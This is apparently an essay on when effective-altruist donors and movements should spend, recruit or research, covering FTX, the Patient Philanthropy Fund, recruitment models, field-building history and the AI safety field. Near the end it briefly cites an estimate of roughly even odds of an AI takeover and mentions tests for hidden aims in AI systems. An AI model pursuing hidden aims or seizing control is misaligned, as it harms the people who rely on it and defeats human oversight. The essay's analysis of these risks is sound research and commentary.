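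The third source concerns donations. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and in the 2018 survey 40% of those who had signed did not report keeping the pledge. Some of them may have given without recording it. Giving What We Can later evaluated its impact and found that the share of members recording donations fell over time, but average giving per member rose, even after inflation. In 2015 it had assumed a decline of 5% a year.

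Both trends are possible if the people who stay become richer and give much more. Dickens also cites a survey in which wealthier members were less likely to drift away. So a movement may lose half its people but very little of its money. A donor who is relying on future gifts should use the giving figures, but somebody who hopes that today's recruits will be doing AI safety research in ten years should use the share of members who stay.

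Dickens argued that slowing this loss deserves much more attention than it gets. Cutting the drift rate from 10% to 5% would benefit the movement about as much as beating the market by five percentage points a year at no extra risk.

### FTX

He also warned in 2020 that a few donors held most of the movement's money, so one failure could do enormous damage. Large donors could in principle spread their wealth among several people with similar aims, but he suspected they didn't trust others enough and didn't take the risk very seriously.

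By 2021 the movement looked much richer. Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, more than a third of it from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Their grant-making arm, the Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September. In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX did not have enough money to repay them. The company went bankrupt within days, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and many people never received grants they had been promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.

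FTX's bankruptcy estate also tried to recover gifts that charities had already received, and Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to return nearly $27 million.

This loss is a poor guide to the hazard rate for patient funds, because most of the FTX fortune had existed for only a year or two, nearly all of it was tied to one company, and an index fund carries no comparable risk. The collapse is much more relevant to Trammell's advice to count the present value of pledged money among a cause's assets. A pledge backed by a founder's shares should count for much less than its face value, because the shares may collapse and the founder may change his mind. Founders Pledge is cautious in its own accounts. New members pledged $549 million in 2024, but its *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) records pledged money as income only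 when the charity receives it.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge acted on its 2020 study by launching the Patient Philanthropy Fund in November 2021, with $1 million from its first supporters. Anyone can contribute. The money goes into a low-cost global stock index fund, and Founders Pledge pays the running costs. A committee of five, including Trammell, Hoeijmakers and Max Daniel, decides on grants.

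The committee may make a large grant when "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity arises", in the words of Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, whether that takes years or centuries. Until then it gives away less than 1% of the fund each year, mainly to keep in practice. It has made four of these small grants:

- $2,000 in 2022 for research on nuclear security;
- $2,000 in 2023 to a fund that works on catastrophic risks;
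- $2,600 in 2024 for British policy work on AI and biotechnology;
- $5,393 in September 2025 to METR, which measures how quickly AI systems are becoming more capable.

A rule this loose avoids the rigidity of Franklin's will, which fixed the dates two centuries ahead and left Boston with a payout in the middle of a budget crisis. It also makes the fund depend almost entirely on the judgement of the committee and its successors. Early plans for the fund included a legally fixed purpose, worded broadly enough to leave room for moral progress, something like providing the greatest benefit to all sentient beings. A purpose that broad would rule out very little, while a narrower one would protect better against drift but might commit the fund to a mistaken goal.

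The marketing claims more than the evidence supports. Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) offers donors the prospect of multiplying a gift by 750,000, which is what a 7% return produces over 200 years if nothing goes wrong. Franklin's money also had 200 years to grow, and it grew roughly 330-fold in Boston and 150-fold in Philadelphia, after adjusting for inflation and allowing for the three-quarters that was to be spent halfway. Shares would probably have done better than his loans to tradesmen, but a hazard rate of 1.3% alone would cut the expected multiple from 750,000 to about 56,000.

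Founders Pledge acknowledged in the same piece that some donors were reconsidering whether to save their money for later because experts now expected advanced AI sooner. It advised donors who shared this concern to hedge by also supporting its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which spends its money now.

The Patient Philanthropy Fund remains small and is not yet independent. By its third anniversary, donations of $1.97 million had grown to about $2.58 million, and the latest published balance is $3,249,320. Legally, the fund is a restricted trust inside Founders Pledge, which at the end of 2024 had enough unrestricted cash for 19 months of operations. The plan is to turn it into a separate charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. With no new gifts and a 7% return, reaching $10 million would take almost 17 years, so the fund will need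 many more donors by 2031 to gain the legal separation that was expected to protect it in the 2020 study.

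## Does building a movement or a field pay off like an investment?

Money in an index fund that returns 7% a year takes about ten years to double. Someone who persuades one equally capable person to join a cause within two years doubles her contribution in a fifth of that time. If every member did the same every two years, the movement would grow by 41% a year, and a movement that began with one person would have more members after 66 years than there are people alive today.

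Real movements stop growing long before that. Recruits need training, some leave, and the supply of people who might be persuaded runs out. Some recruits would have joined anyway, so the recruiter can't take credit for their work. A movement that grows quickly may also take in less committed people or make enemies. Whether recruiting beats a financial investment depends on how soon these limits start to matter and whether the recruits become useful before the critical time.

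### The haste consideration

The best-known argument for recruiting early dates from effective altruism's first years. Matt Wage (2012), in *The haste consideration*, compares two ways a person could spend her life. She could do nothing altruistic for two years and then devote the rest of her life to improving the world. Or she could spend those two years persuading someone at least as effective as herself to devote their life to improving the world, and then do nothing altruistic herself. The recruit will do at least as much good as she would have done, so the two years of recruiting are worth at least as much as all the later years she would have spent improving the world.

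Wage concluded that resources for improving the world are vastly more valuable if people have them sooner. He considered several years of study without any altruistic work a major drawback of a career. A patient longtermist would give almost the opposite advice to a graduate considering a five-year doctorate.

The conclusion follows largely from the way Wage sets up the comparison. He assumes that the recruit is at least as effective as the recruiter and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. If she would have joined a year later anyway, the recruiter has gained only one year of her work. A movement also has to turn to direct work at some point, because if every member recruited a replacement and then stopped, nobody would ever work on the problem. The argument favours direct work whenever that does more good than recruiting, but it doesn't help anyone work out when this happens.

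*How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, an EA Forum piece written nine years later, claims that nobody in effective altruism still seemed to believe the argument. It puts the movement's growth at more than 50% a year around 2010 and about 10% a year between 2018 and 2020, and reports a similar slowdown in AI safety. These are one insider's figures, but such a large fall is hard to reconcile with steady compounding. The movement loses an estimated 10% of its members each year, so to grow by 10% it must recruit the equivalent of a fifth of its membership.

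Individual recruiters also see diminishing returns. The author's most successful recruits were close friends from school and from a local discussion group, and later attempts achieved less. Friends of friends are harder to persuade, and recruiting gets harder after university. The piece suggests that some students should spend about one full-time month on recruiting and others a year. The most talented may do better to prepare for careers in research or policy instead.

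### When a recruit pays off

An example shows how much the delay and the other losses matter. Suppose that a year of recruiting produces the equivalent of half a full-time worker, that recruits start work after two years of training, and that they then leave at a rate of 10% a year. Suppose also that they are as productive as the recruiter. These are assumptions, chosen to make the calculation easy to follow.

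Let y be the number of workers gained, D the delay and a the attrition rate. After T years, the recruits have done

(y/a) × (1 − e^(−a(T−D)))

years of work. With these inputs, the total reaches one year after about 4.2 years. Recruiting has then overtaken the year of direct work that the recruiter gave up. If half the recruits would have come anyway, y falls to 0.25 and the break-even point moves to about 7.1 years.

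| Share who would have come anyway | 5% attrition | 10% attrition | 20% attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 years | 4.2 years | 4.6 years |
| Half | 6.5 years | 7.1 years | 10 years |
| Three-quarters | 12.2 years | 18.1 years | Never |

Attrition makes little difference when none of the recruits would have joined anyway, because they make up for the work spent recruiting them before many of them leave. It matters much more when most would have joined anyway. In the long run, the recruits add y/a years of work, where a is the attrition rate. That is five years in the main case and two and a half if half would have joined anyway. If y is smaller than a, recruiting never makes up for the work spent on it, however late the critical time comes.

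The break-even point is a good guide only for someone who knows the date of AGI. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving every year and the recruits' work stops counting when it arrives. In the main case, recruiting does more expected good than direct work as long as that chance is below about 22% a year. At that threshold, the median arrival date is about three years away. If half the recruits would have come anyway, the threshold falls to about 10% a year, with a median a little under seven years away. Recruiting therefore remains worthwhile on fairly short timelines, but only if the recruiter changes people's plans.

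### How much does an earlier start add?

The example leaves out recruits who go on to recruit others. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, includes them, but assumes that a movement eventually reaches a maximum size. As in Max Daniel's objection to early movement-building, an extra member then only brings later growth forward. The additional work is

(eventual size − current size) × time gained.

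Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains ten a day and will eventually have 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by a day, which adds 90,000 person-days of work, or about 250 years. Each recruit is worth roughly 25 years of work. That falls to about two and a half years if the movement will stop at 20,000 members, and rises to about 2,500 years if it will reach ten million. On this model, a movement should turn to direct work once it has done most of its growing, or as soon as it becomes clear that it will never be large.

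A critical date reduces the value of a recruit further. The extra work done by any date is the time gained multiplied by the growth in membership by then. A donor who cares only about work done before AGI should therefore replace the eventual size in the formula with the size when AGI arrives. If the movement in the example keeps growing at its initial rate of 36.5% a year and AGI arrives after three years, it will have about 30,000 members by then. A recruit is then worth about five and a half years of work instead of 25, even with no training time or attrition.

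Cotton-Barratt also assumes that existing members cause most of the growth. If outside events such as the spread of a new technology cause it instead, an extra member today may have much less effect on later membership. This is a serious complication for AI safety, because striking progress in AI brings people into the field whether or not anyone recruits them.

His own numbers for effective altruism show how hard the inputs are to estimate. He assumed 3,000 members and ten new ones a day, which would more than double the movement in a year. He gave it a one in ten chance of eventually reaching at least 50 million people, and valued a new member at about $300,000 of direct work. He said the inputs were "basically pulled out of my head" but would have been mildly surprised if the results were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. In the forum discussion of *How valuable is movement growth?*,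 one reader said a larger error would not be surprising and doubted that the movement could become very large. They added that growth could end because the movement had reached everyone it could efficiently persuade, even with plenty of useful work left. The slowdown by 2018 supports the reader's caution.

### Reputation and dilution

Fast recruitment can reduce a movement's eventual size. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes publicity, which makes more people aware of a movement, from advocacy, which makes people like it more. He imagines a movement of 10,000 that gains ten people a day and is on course for a million. A controversial stunt brings in 300 people at once but puts off 1% of everyone who might have joined. The movement will eventually be smaller by 10,000, and over the twenty years after it reaches full size, the stunt destroys more than twice as much work as it creates. The stunt looks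 worthwhile only if it is judged by the movement's current size, where 1% is just 100 people.

At full size, the stunt takes about eight years to do more harm than good. Anyone who expects the critical time before then has a reason to accept the controversy, which is one of the uglier implications of short timelines. This reasoning is also risky, because a movement that has alienated people would be poorly placed if the critical time came late.

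Small changes in attitude can have large effects when only a tiny part of the population is willing to join. If attitudes follow a bell curve among a billion people, lowering the enthusiasm needed to join from 3.8 to 3.7 standard deviations above average would raise eventual membership from 72,000 to about 107,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore thought effective altruism should generally prefer advocacy to publicity, although he admitted that his numbers for attitude changes were even cruder than his others.

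In a foreword added in 2017, he said he had overlooked the effort that communication and coordination take, which increases as a movement grows. Returns to work on a problem also diminish, so doubling the membership may produce much less than twice the value. A movement against global poverty can use more supporters at almost any size. A technical field may need only a small community, which might ideally include most of the people who are very well placed to contribute and few others. Recruiting everyone who is sympathetic could get in the way of those doing the work.

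### A model with both people and money

A movement can also use money to gain members, or ask its members to earn money for it. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) describes a movement that divides its people and money between recruitment and direct work. Its savings earn interest, but its membership shrinks unless it replaces those who leave.

They call a movement patient if its discount rate δ is low enough. In the symbols used earlier for spending, with g for the yearly growth of labour productivity, the condition is

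δ < r − γg.

With a return of 5%, γ at 1.5 and productivity growth of 2%, a movement is patient if δ is below 2%. On plausible assumptions about recruitment, the number of people in a patient movement approaches a fixed level while its spending keeps growing. For instance, a movement that can recruit at most 500 people a year and loses 10% of its members annually can't stay above 5,000 members. Near that size, most recruitment only replaces people who leave.

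As savings grow and the membership doesn't, people become scarce relative to money. The movement should eventually stop asking its members to take well-paid jobs in order to donate ("earning to give"), though this may still suit people who are exceptionally good at earning. Sempere and Trammell rejected Trammell's 2020 argument that the ratio of money to people would fluctuate and donations would therefore remain just as valuable in the long run. They were unsure whether effective altruism should phase out earning to give yet. The collapse of FTX in 2022 showed how quickly money can become scarce again.

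An earlier working draft, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere, 2021), contains the model's most useful advice about when to turn to direct work. Suppose that money spent on recruitment initially returns 10% a year, that the return falls as spending rises, and that savings return 6%. The movement should increase its recruitment budget until the return on the next dollar falls to just above 6%. This budget is the same however rich the movement is, so a small movement that can't borrow may have to spend nearly all its money on recruitment at first, while a rich one can afford the whole amount immediately and spend the rest of its money on other things.

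The draft also finds that, if wages rise in line with productivity, nearly all labour should eventually go to direct work when (r − δ)/γ, the rate at which a patient funder's spending should grow, is greater than the rate at which membership grows without paid recruitment. In the draft's example, a return (r) of 6%, a discount rate (δ) of 0.5% and a γ of 1.1 give spending growth of 5% a year. The example assumes that membership would shrink by 5% a year without recruitment, so the condition is easily met. Recruitment would be favoured in the long run only if enough people joined unprompted to replace those who left and increase membership by more than 5% a year.

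These long-run results depend heavily on how hard recruitment becomes. In the Sempere draft's example, membership grows by about 3% a year forever, whereas in the later version it settles at a fixed size. It would not level off if extra money could always buy more recruits at a reasonable price. Neither version includes a critical date, research that makes later work more effective, or spending that lowers the risk of catastrophe. A movement worried about AGI should give more weight to the comparison of returns today than to the model's results many decades from now.

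### What happened in other fields

Most evidence on the returns to field-building is historical. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for young fields that donors had tried to enlarge, partly to learn how to build up research on the risks of advanced AI. He found that obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences, courses, professorships and research centres, often work.

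Bioethics is his most thorough case study. The Rockefeller Foundation and other donors paid for the Hastings Center, founded in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute in 1971. Within three years, the second institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Donors had spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million by the end of the 1970s. In a 1972 survey of American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% required one, and many used a textbook written by staff of the Kennedy institute. Bioethicists also shaped important early laws and court decisions.

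The donors were also lucky. American doctors had largely stopped making authoritative statements on medical ethics, just as heart transplants and research scandals created a demand for them. In Europe, where medical societies kept control of the subject, bioethicists had much less influence. Muehlhauser thought bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, but he couldn't say by how much. People still disagree about whether its influence was good.

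Law and economics, the use of economic analysis in legal scholarship, has better figures on training. Its main organiser, Henry Manne, ran seminars that 40% of federal judges had attended by 1990. He also started a fellowship that helped economics students take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows got academic posts. Conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the subject between 1985 and 1989. The fellowship's rate of about half an academic per fellow is close to the half a worker in the recruiting example, but the example's figure is per year of recruiting. Nobody knows how many of the 16 would have become academics without the fellowship.

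Success usually took a long time. Bioethics took about ten years to gain real influence. Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economic thought, began with a meeting of 26 intellectuals in 1938 and became the dominant economic view in the United States and Britain only around 1980. Its leaders invested in academics and writers for decades, but its policies also benefited large companies and rich people, who paid to spread them. AI safety asks some of the richest companies in the world to accept costs and limits, so it can't rely on similar support.

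Two of the fields grew very little. Advocates of cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom) sought popular attention before they had done much scientific work. They also spoke dismissively of the cryobiologists and chemists whose help they needed, and those scientists responded by trying to keep them out. Only about 250 people had been frozen by the time Muehlhauser wrote. He thought the hostility might have slowed both fields, but their central claims were doubtful anyway, which may be enough to explain the failure.

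We can't estimate an average return from these cases. Muehlhauser chose them partly because they resembled AI safety and had good sources, and he looked at most of them only briefly. Historians are also less likely to have written about fields that disappeared early. But the cases do show that a few million dollars can sometimes change a profession, and that somebody who expects AGI within five years can't count on a field growing at the usual pace to gain influence in time.

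### The AI safety field

AI safety is much larger than it was when Muehlhauser wrote, but still small. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked on it full-time in 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 technical researchers. The total therefore grew by about 40% a year, and the technical part by about 26%. McAleese built up these estimates from individual organisations, and they depend on which employees of AI companies count as safety researchers. Part of the increase may come from a fuller count.

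If these figures are roughly right, the slowdown in AI safety that *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* reported did not last. Much of the later growth probably came from the attention that followed ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, which makes it harder to credit recruiters with the increase. But that attention may have made training more valuable, because more people wanted to enter the field than experienced researchers could easily supervise.

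A few donors provide a disproportionate share of the money for such work. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. That figure is planned spending and doesn't measure the quality of the resulting research.

The training programme MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has published some of the best evidence on outcomes. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% said they were working, in a job or independently, on AI alignment or control, which means making AI systems pursue the intended aims or limiting the harm they can do if they don't. One person (about 1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities.

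Former participants who have left the field may be less likely to answer such a survey. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked in safety, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS has since reported a share of about 80% for a larger group, which makes the bottom of that range unlikely. All these figures come from the programme or its participants, and nobody outside it has measured how useful their research is.

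The figures also don't show how many people MATS brought into the field. It selects applicants who already want to work on AI safety, and many of them would have found another way in. Judging by the figures in the table, few alumni seem to leave, so the share who would have entered the field anyway matters more than the number who leave. A programme could measure that share fairly well by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place, or by holding a lottery among applicants it finds hard to rank. If most of the rejected applicants were working in safety three years later, the programme's main benefit would be better or faster training, which is worth much less than a whole career.

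### A broad movement or a narrow field?

Someone with a year to spend on recruitment could bring people into longtermism generally or train them specifically for AI safety. These options differ in how soon they help and in what happens if AGI comes late.

| | Broad longtermist movement | Narrow AI safety field |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Longer, since recruits must still choose a problem and train for it | Shorter, especially for people with relevant technical skills |
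| If AGI comes late | Members can move to other problems if they are willing | Skills may become obsolete, and specialists may not want to move |
| Main risk of harm | A bad reputation, or loyalty to outdated priorities | Helping AI developers build more capable systems sooner |

Suppose both kinds of recruiting yield half a safety worker per year, but a specialist starts after two years and a general recruit after four. With 10% attrition and AGI in five years, the specialists do 1.3 years of work and the general recruits do less than half a year. If AGI is 20 years away, the totals are 4.2 and 4.0 years. A small advantage from being able to change direction would then make the broad movement the better choice.

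That advantage may be smaller than people hope. In the discussion of *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, a reader imagined someone who spends 2015 recruiting for effective altruism instead of working on a problem herself, and gains two years of other people's work. By 2020 she thinks a different problem is ten times as important, but only a quarter of her recruits have moved to it. Those recruits' half-year of work is still worth five years on the old problem, so recruiting was an even better choice than it first seemed. Not counting the recruits who stay behind, recruiting would be worse than direct work only if fewer than one in 20 moved.

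The author accepted the arithmetic but thought members had in practice changed their views only a little, and people who join because of one problem tend to stay with it. Recruiters also lose time they could have spent thinking, and become more fixed in their ideas. A broad movement is therefore useful as insurance against late AGI only if it attracts people interested in the general question of how to do good. Telling people that AI is the urgent answer may bring in more recruits, but they will be less flexible.

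The most serious worry about the narrow field is that it may speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, partly to gain some influence over its approach to safety, and OpenAI went on to lead the commercial race. Safety-minded researchers also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models easier to direct, and it helped turn them into popular products.

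Defenders of field-building reply that AI developers already have plenty of money and talented applicants, so a few extra people make little difference to the speed of progress. They add that somebody has to do safety work inside the companies, where researchers have the fullest access to the newest models, and that if everyone who worries about AI stays away, less worried people will make the decisions. The first argument is persuasive for ordinary engineers but weaker for early employees and researchers with unusual ideas, who are harder to replace. It also weakens the case for field-building, because a company that could easily replace an engineer might easily replace a safety researcher too, in which case the recruit does little good in either job.

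If one recruit in five in the recruiting example ends up making AI more capable, and does as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the net yield falls from 0.5 to 0.3 workers and the break-even point moves from 4.2 to 6.1 years. If each of those harmful recruits does four times as much harm, the year of recruiting has no net benefit. In the MATS survey, 56 people reported doing safety work and one reported working on capabilities, so that one person would have to do as much harm as the other 56 do good to cancel out their work. This comparison may overstate the programme's benefit, because the survey counts a safety job at an AI company as a success even if the research mostly helps the company sell a better product.

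## How much is research worth before acting?

A movement can also prepare by researching what it should do. This research brings in no money and few people, but it can help the movement use its money and people more effectively.

The donor in the earlier example could raise her chance of making the right decision from 60% to 80%, so the better information was worth up to 0.2 of the value at stake. MacAskill gets this figure from a standard rule that information is worth the expected value of her best decision with it, minus the expected value of her best decision without it. Research is therefore worth nothing to her if she would fund the same project whatever it found. In this example, she could spend as much as a quarter of her budget on research, since three-quarters of the budget does as much good at 80% as the whole budget does at 60%. The 80% already allows for the chance that the research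 will mislead her.

### An answer that comes too late

Suppose the donor wants to influence the rules a government will write for a new technology. If she will know when the deadline is near, she can wait for the research and act on her best guess if it isn't finished by then. The research is then worth 0.2 times the chance that it finishes in time, or 0.1 at even odds.

Often she will have no warning before the government acts, and if she is still waiting then, she gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the decision is still open when the answer arrives. Waiting is worth 0.8p and acting now is worth 0.6, so she should wait only if p is above 75%. If the opportunity has a 10% chance of disappearing each year, she should wait only if the answer will take less than about 2.7 years. The limit is about 14 years if the chance is 2% a year, and about 1.3 years if it is 20%.

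A donor could spend most of her money now and use a little for research to guide how she spends the rest. Other donors can use the results too, so a study that comes too late for one decision may still inform another.

### What should come first?

Some kinds of work gain much more from waiting than others. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, called the main reason for delay "nearsightedness". The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer might learn afterwards that another risk mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. She couldn't be blamed for not foreseeing this, but she could have relied less on luck by doing the work later.

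Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He cited a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Losing nine-tenths of the value over those 25 years works out to about 9% a year. At that rate, research done five years early keeps more than 60% of its value, so nearsightedness matters much less once the threat is close.

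Other effects favour early work. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes effort until it changes course, so it is more valuable to find the right course early. Training and better organisation also bring benefits for longer if they come early, provided the improvements last and take little effort to maintain. Growth is the most familiar case. Ord thought that an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, but he warned that growing too fast might change a movement's values or cause it to collapse. He estimated that using labour for growth or for finding a better direction could plausibly be ten times as valuable in 2014 as later. Both this estimate and the figure of a tenth were guesses.

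He was least sure about what he called serial depth. Some research has to go through many stages in order, just as builders can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first, so adding people at the last minute doesn't help much. But the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years early, and he couldn't say how much longer research with many stages would need.

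Suppose a field of 100 researchers expects the critical time in ten years. One of them could study which risks from AI deserve the most attention. If her results would make everyone's work 10% more valuable, finishing after one year would add the equivalent of 90 years of one researcher's work, while finishing after eight would add only 20. A colleague could instead develop a test for hidden aims in one particular design of AI system. If there is a 20% chance each year that developers will switch to a design on which the test fails, a test finished nine years before the critical time has a 13% chance of still working then, compared with 64% for one finished two years before.

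The study should therefore come first, and the test should mostly wait. But if the test takes three two-year stages, someone has to start it by the end of the fourth year, even though developers may change the design before the test is ready.

Early technical research can also help set direction. Ord noted that it may be the only way to learn whether a risk is credible, or to win the academic respect that draws in more researchers, and that it would be extremely hard to sustain a movement for long on abstractions alone. After writing the essay, he added Cotton-Barratt's point that if the danger arrives early, few people will have worked on it, so each additional worker will have made more difference. Some direct work is therefore worth doing early as a hedge.

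Ord advised putting more effort into direction, training and growth for a decade, which ended in 2024, and concentrating on specific risks in the decades after that. Expected AI timelines have also shortened. Forethought, the research group MacAskill helped to found, said in March 2025 that AI systems would most likely be doing most AI research within two to eight years. At a loss of 9% a year, safety research done two years ahead keeps about five-sixths of its value, and research done eight years ahead keeps about half. Ord's reasoning therefore supports much more direct work now than it did when he wrote.

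### Has this kind of research led to better action?

The idea of nuclear winter, a severe cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, gave people reason to fear that a nuclear war could cause famine even in countries that no bomb had hit. It is harder to show that anyone acted better as a result. The superpowers began to cut their arsenals later in the 1980s, but the improving relations between them may be enough to explain the cuts.

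MacAskill may be right that few people would have ranked existential risk above other causes without population ethics, but they didn't need it to care about human survival. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955 that nuclear war might end the human race. Philosophers later developed a way to compare a small reduction in that danger with, say, curing a disease.

Research has sometimes weakened the case for the movement's own priorities. Thorstad (2022) argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk tend to make reducing it look less valuable, because a constantly high risk leaves less future to protect. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point gains about 50 years if the risk is 2% in every century, but only five years if it is 20%. A donor can avoid this conclusion if she has good reasons to expect the risk to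 fall sharply after a time of perils.

The strongest example is probably early research on AI risk. Forethought's *Donate* calls early work by Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano crucial for starting much of today's effort to make AI safe. Forethought has an interest in this claim because it is raising money for similar research, but the claim is plausible. The basic idea was not enough to start a field of AI safety, since none followed when Turing and Good raised the possibility of danger decades earlier.

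Christiano's career shows how much influence research can have and how hard its value is to judge. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, later led safety at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Yet *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He also thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the available fixes.

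Early researchers clearly changed what some very able people worked on, but whether they reduced the danger is much less certain, partly because others might have taken up the problem once deep learning began to succeed. If others would have started five years later, the early researchers deserve credit for five years of a small field's work and for helping to prevent any bad decisions that were avoided during that time.

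### Would more research help?

Some uncertainty about the distant future may never shrink. Philosophers use "cluelessness" for the worry that an action's remote effects could be enormous while we have no idea whether they will be good or bad. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for research on how to do the most good, published several papers on the subject, including Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). Its researchers also disagreed about how to value tiny chances of enormous benefits, one of the research gaps MacAskill had pointed out in 2020. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that such a chance can be better than a certain but modest benefit, while Jacob Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) defends the more cautious view.

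Research is useful if it improves the odds of a good decision, even if it leaves uncertainty. Some effects, such as whether a policy makes extinction in the next few decades less likely, are easier to judge than others. If research can't improve our decisions, that is a reason to act on what we already know, because waiting then loses one of its main benefits.

A more practical danger is that people will always find another question to answer before they act. MacAskill expects learning to level off, which would weaken the case for waiting, and thinks it may already have been slowing for 50 years. But people might not recognise the slowdown until long after it has begun.

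The risk of losing the opportunity gives a clearer rule for when to stop researching. If there is a 10% chance each year that the opportunity will disappear, another year of research must raise a 60% chance of choosing well to about 67%, or an 80% chance to about 89%, to justify the delay. Once the chance is above 90%, even certainty would not justify another year. The required gain rises while further gains become harder to find, so a donor who accounts for this risk will eventually stop researching.

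MacAskill calls moral progress the most important reason to prefer that someone in 1600 had passed her resources on to us. But we judge that progress by our own values, and people at the end of almost any history would probably approve of the changes that led to theirs. Our successors might know more than we do but care less about others.

His method can allow for this, because it compares future people with us by our own standards. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they will share our basic concerns and decide correctly 80% of the time, and a 30% chance that their values will be worse and they will decide correctly only 20% of the time. On average they will be right 62% of the time, barely better than the donor's 60%. If the chance of worse values rises to 40%, the average falls to 56% and she should spend the money herself.

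Parfit was more hopeful. In a passage of *Reasons and Persons* that MacAskill quotes, Parfit wrote that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage because disbelief in God had only recently become common. He thought nobody could yet predict whether people would eventually agree about ethics, as they do about mathematics. This is a good reason to fund moral philosophy, but a weaker reason to leave a fortune to people living 200 years from now.

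### The research institutes

Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005, on 16 April 2024. The philosophy faculty had told the institute to stop hiring and raising money, and later decided not to renew its staff's contracts. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, the researcher Anders Sandberg blamed bureaucratic obstacles in a final report. But Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* notes that the faculty's own reasons never became public.

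The Global Priorities Institute operated from 2018 until the end of July 2025. It aimed both to answer its research questions and to interest other academics in them. It held 20 workshops and trained young economists who went on to universities such as Stanford and MIT. Its own published history gives no reason for the closure.

Research of this kind is cheap compared with the spending it could guide. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the institute totaling £2,395,000 (about $3.1 million). Suppose that donors have $40 million to spend, about what Open Philanthropy planned for technical AI safety over five months in 2025, and a 60% chance of choosing well. Spending $3.1 million on research would break even if it raised that chance to 65%. If they had $400 million, an increase of half a percentage point would be enough. But nobody has measured how much the institute's papers improved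 anyone's decisions.

Forethought began in mid-2024, using what remained of the legal and administrative structure of an older foundation for global priorities research that wound down its fellowships. It studies how to handle very fast AI progress, including the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power. MacAskill left his post at Oxford to work there, and Forethought's *William MacAskill* lists his 2026 articles on subjects such as AI character and international AI projects. Research on how to do good across centuries has lost much of its institutional support, while research on the next decade has gained some. By Ord's analysis, this shift is right for anyone who expects AGI soon. If AGI comes late, too few people may have been working on the older questions.

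Forethought says that it advises staff at AI companies and that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems, which now puts extreme concentration of power second. These claims suggest the research influences people's priorities, but they are self-reported and don't show that anyone is safer. In *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, one of its researchers described writing documents "with unclear prospects of getting anywhere" and worried about an echo chamber. An echo chamber would make the research less valuable, because people who already agree are less likely to find the evidence that would change a donor's mind.

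Forethought's budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for 16 if it could raise more. According to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it already had enough money to cover the smaller budget until mid-December 2026 and wanted another $3.9 million to grow and keep going until June 2027. It planned to spend more of its effort on getting companies and governments to use its findings, and it was still publishing research in October 2026.

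## How should uncertain AI timelines set the rate of spending?

A funder who worries about AGI needs a spending plan that allows for uncertainty about when it will arrive, which Trammell's formulas leave out. She will have money she can no longer use if she spends too slowly and AGI comes early, or nothing left if she spends too quickly and it comes late. Published forecasts don't settle how fast she should spend, because as of late 2026 they differ by more than twenty years.

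### Forecasts in late 2026

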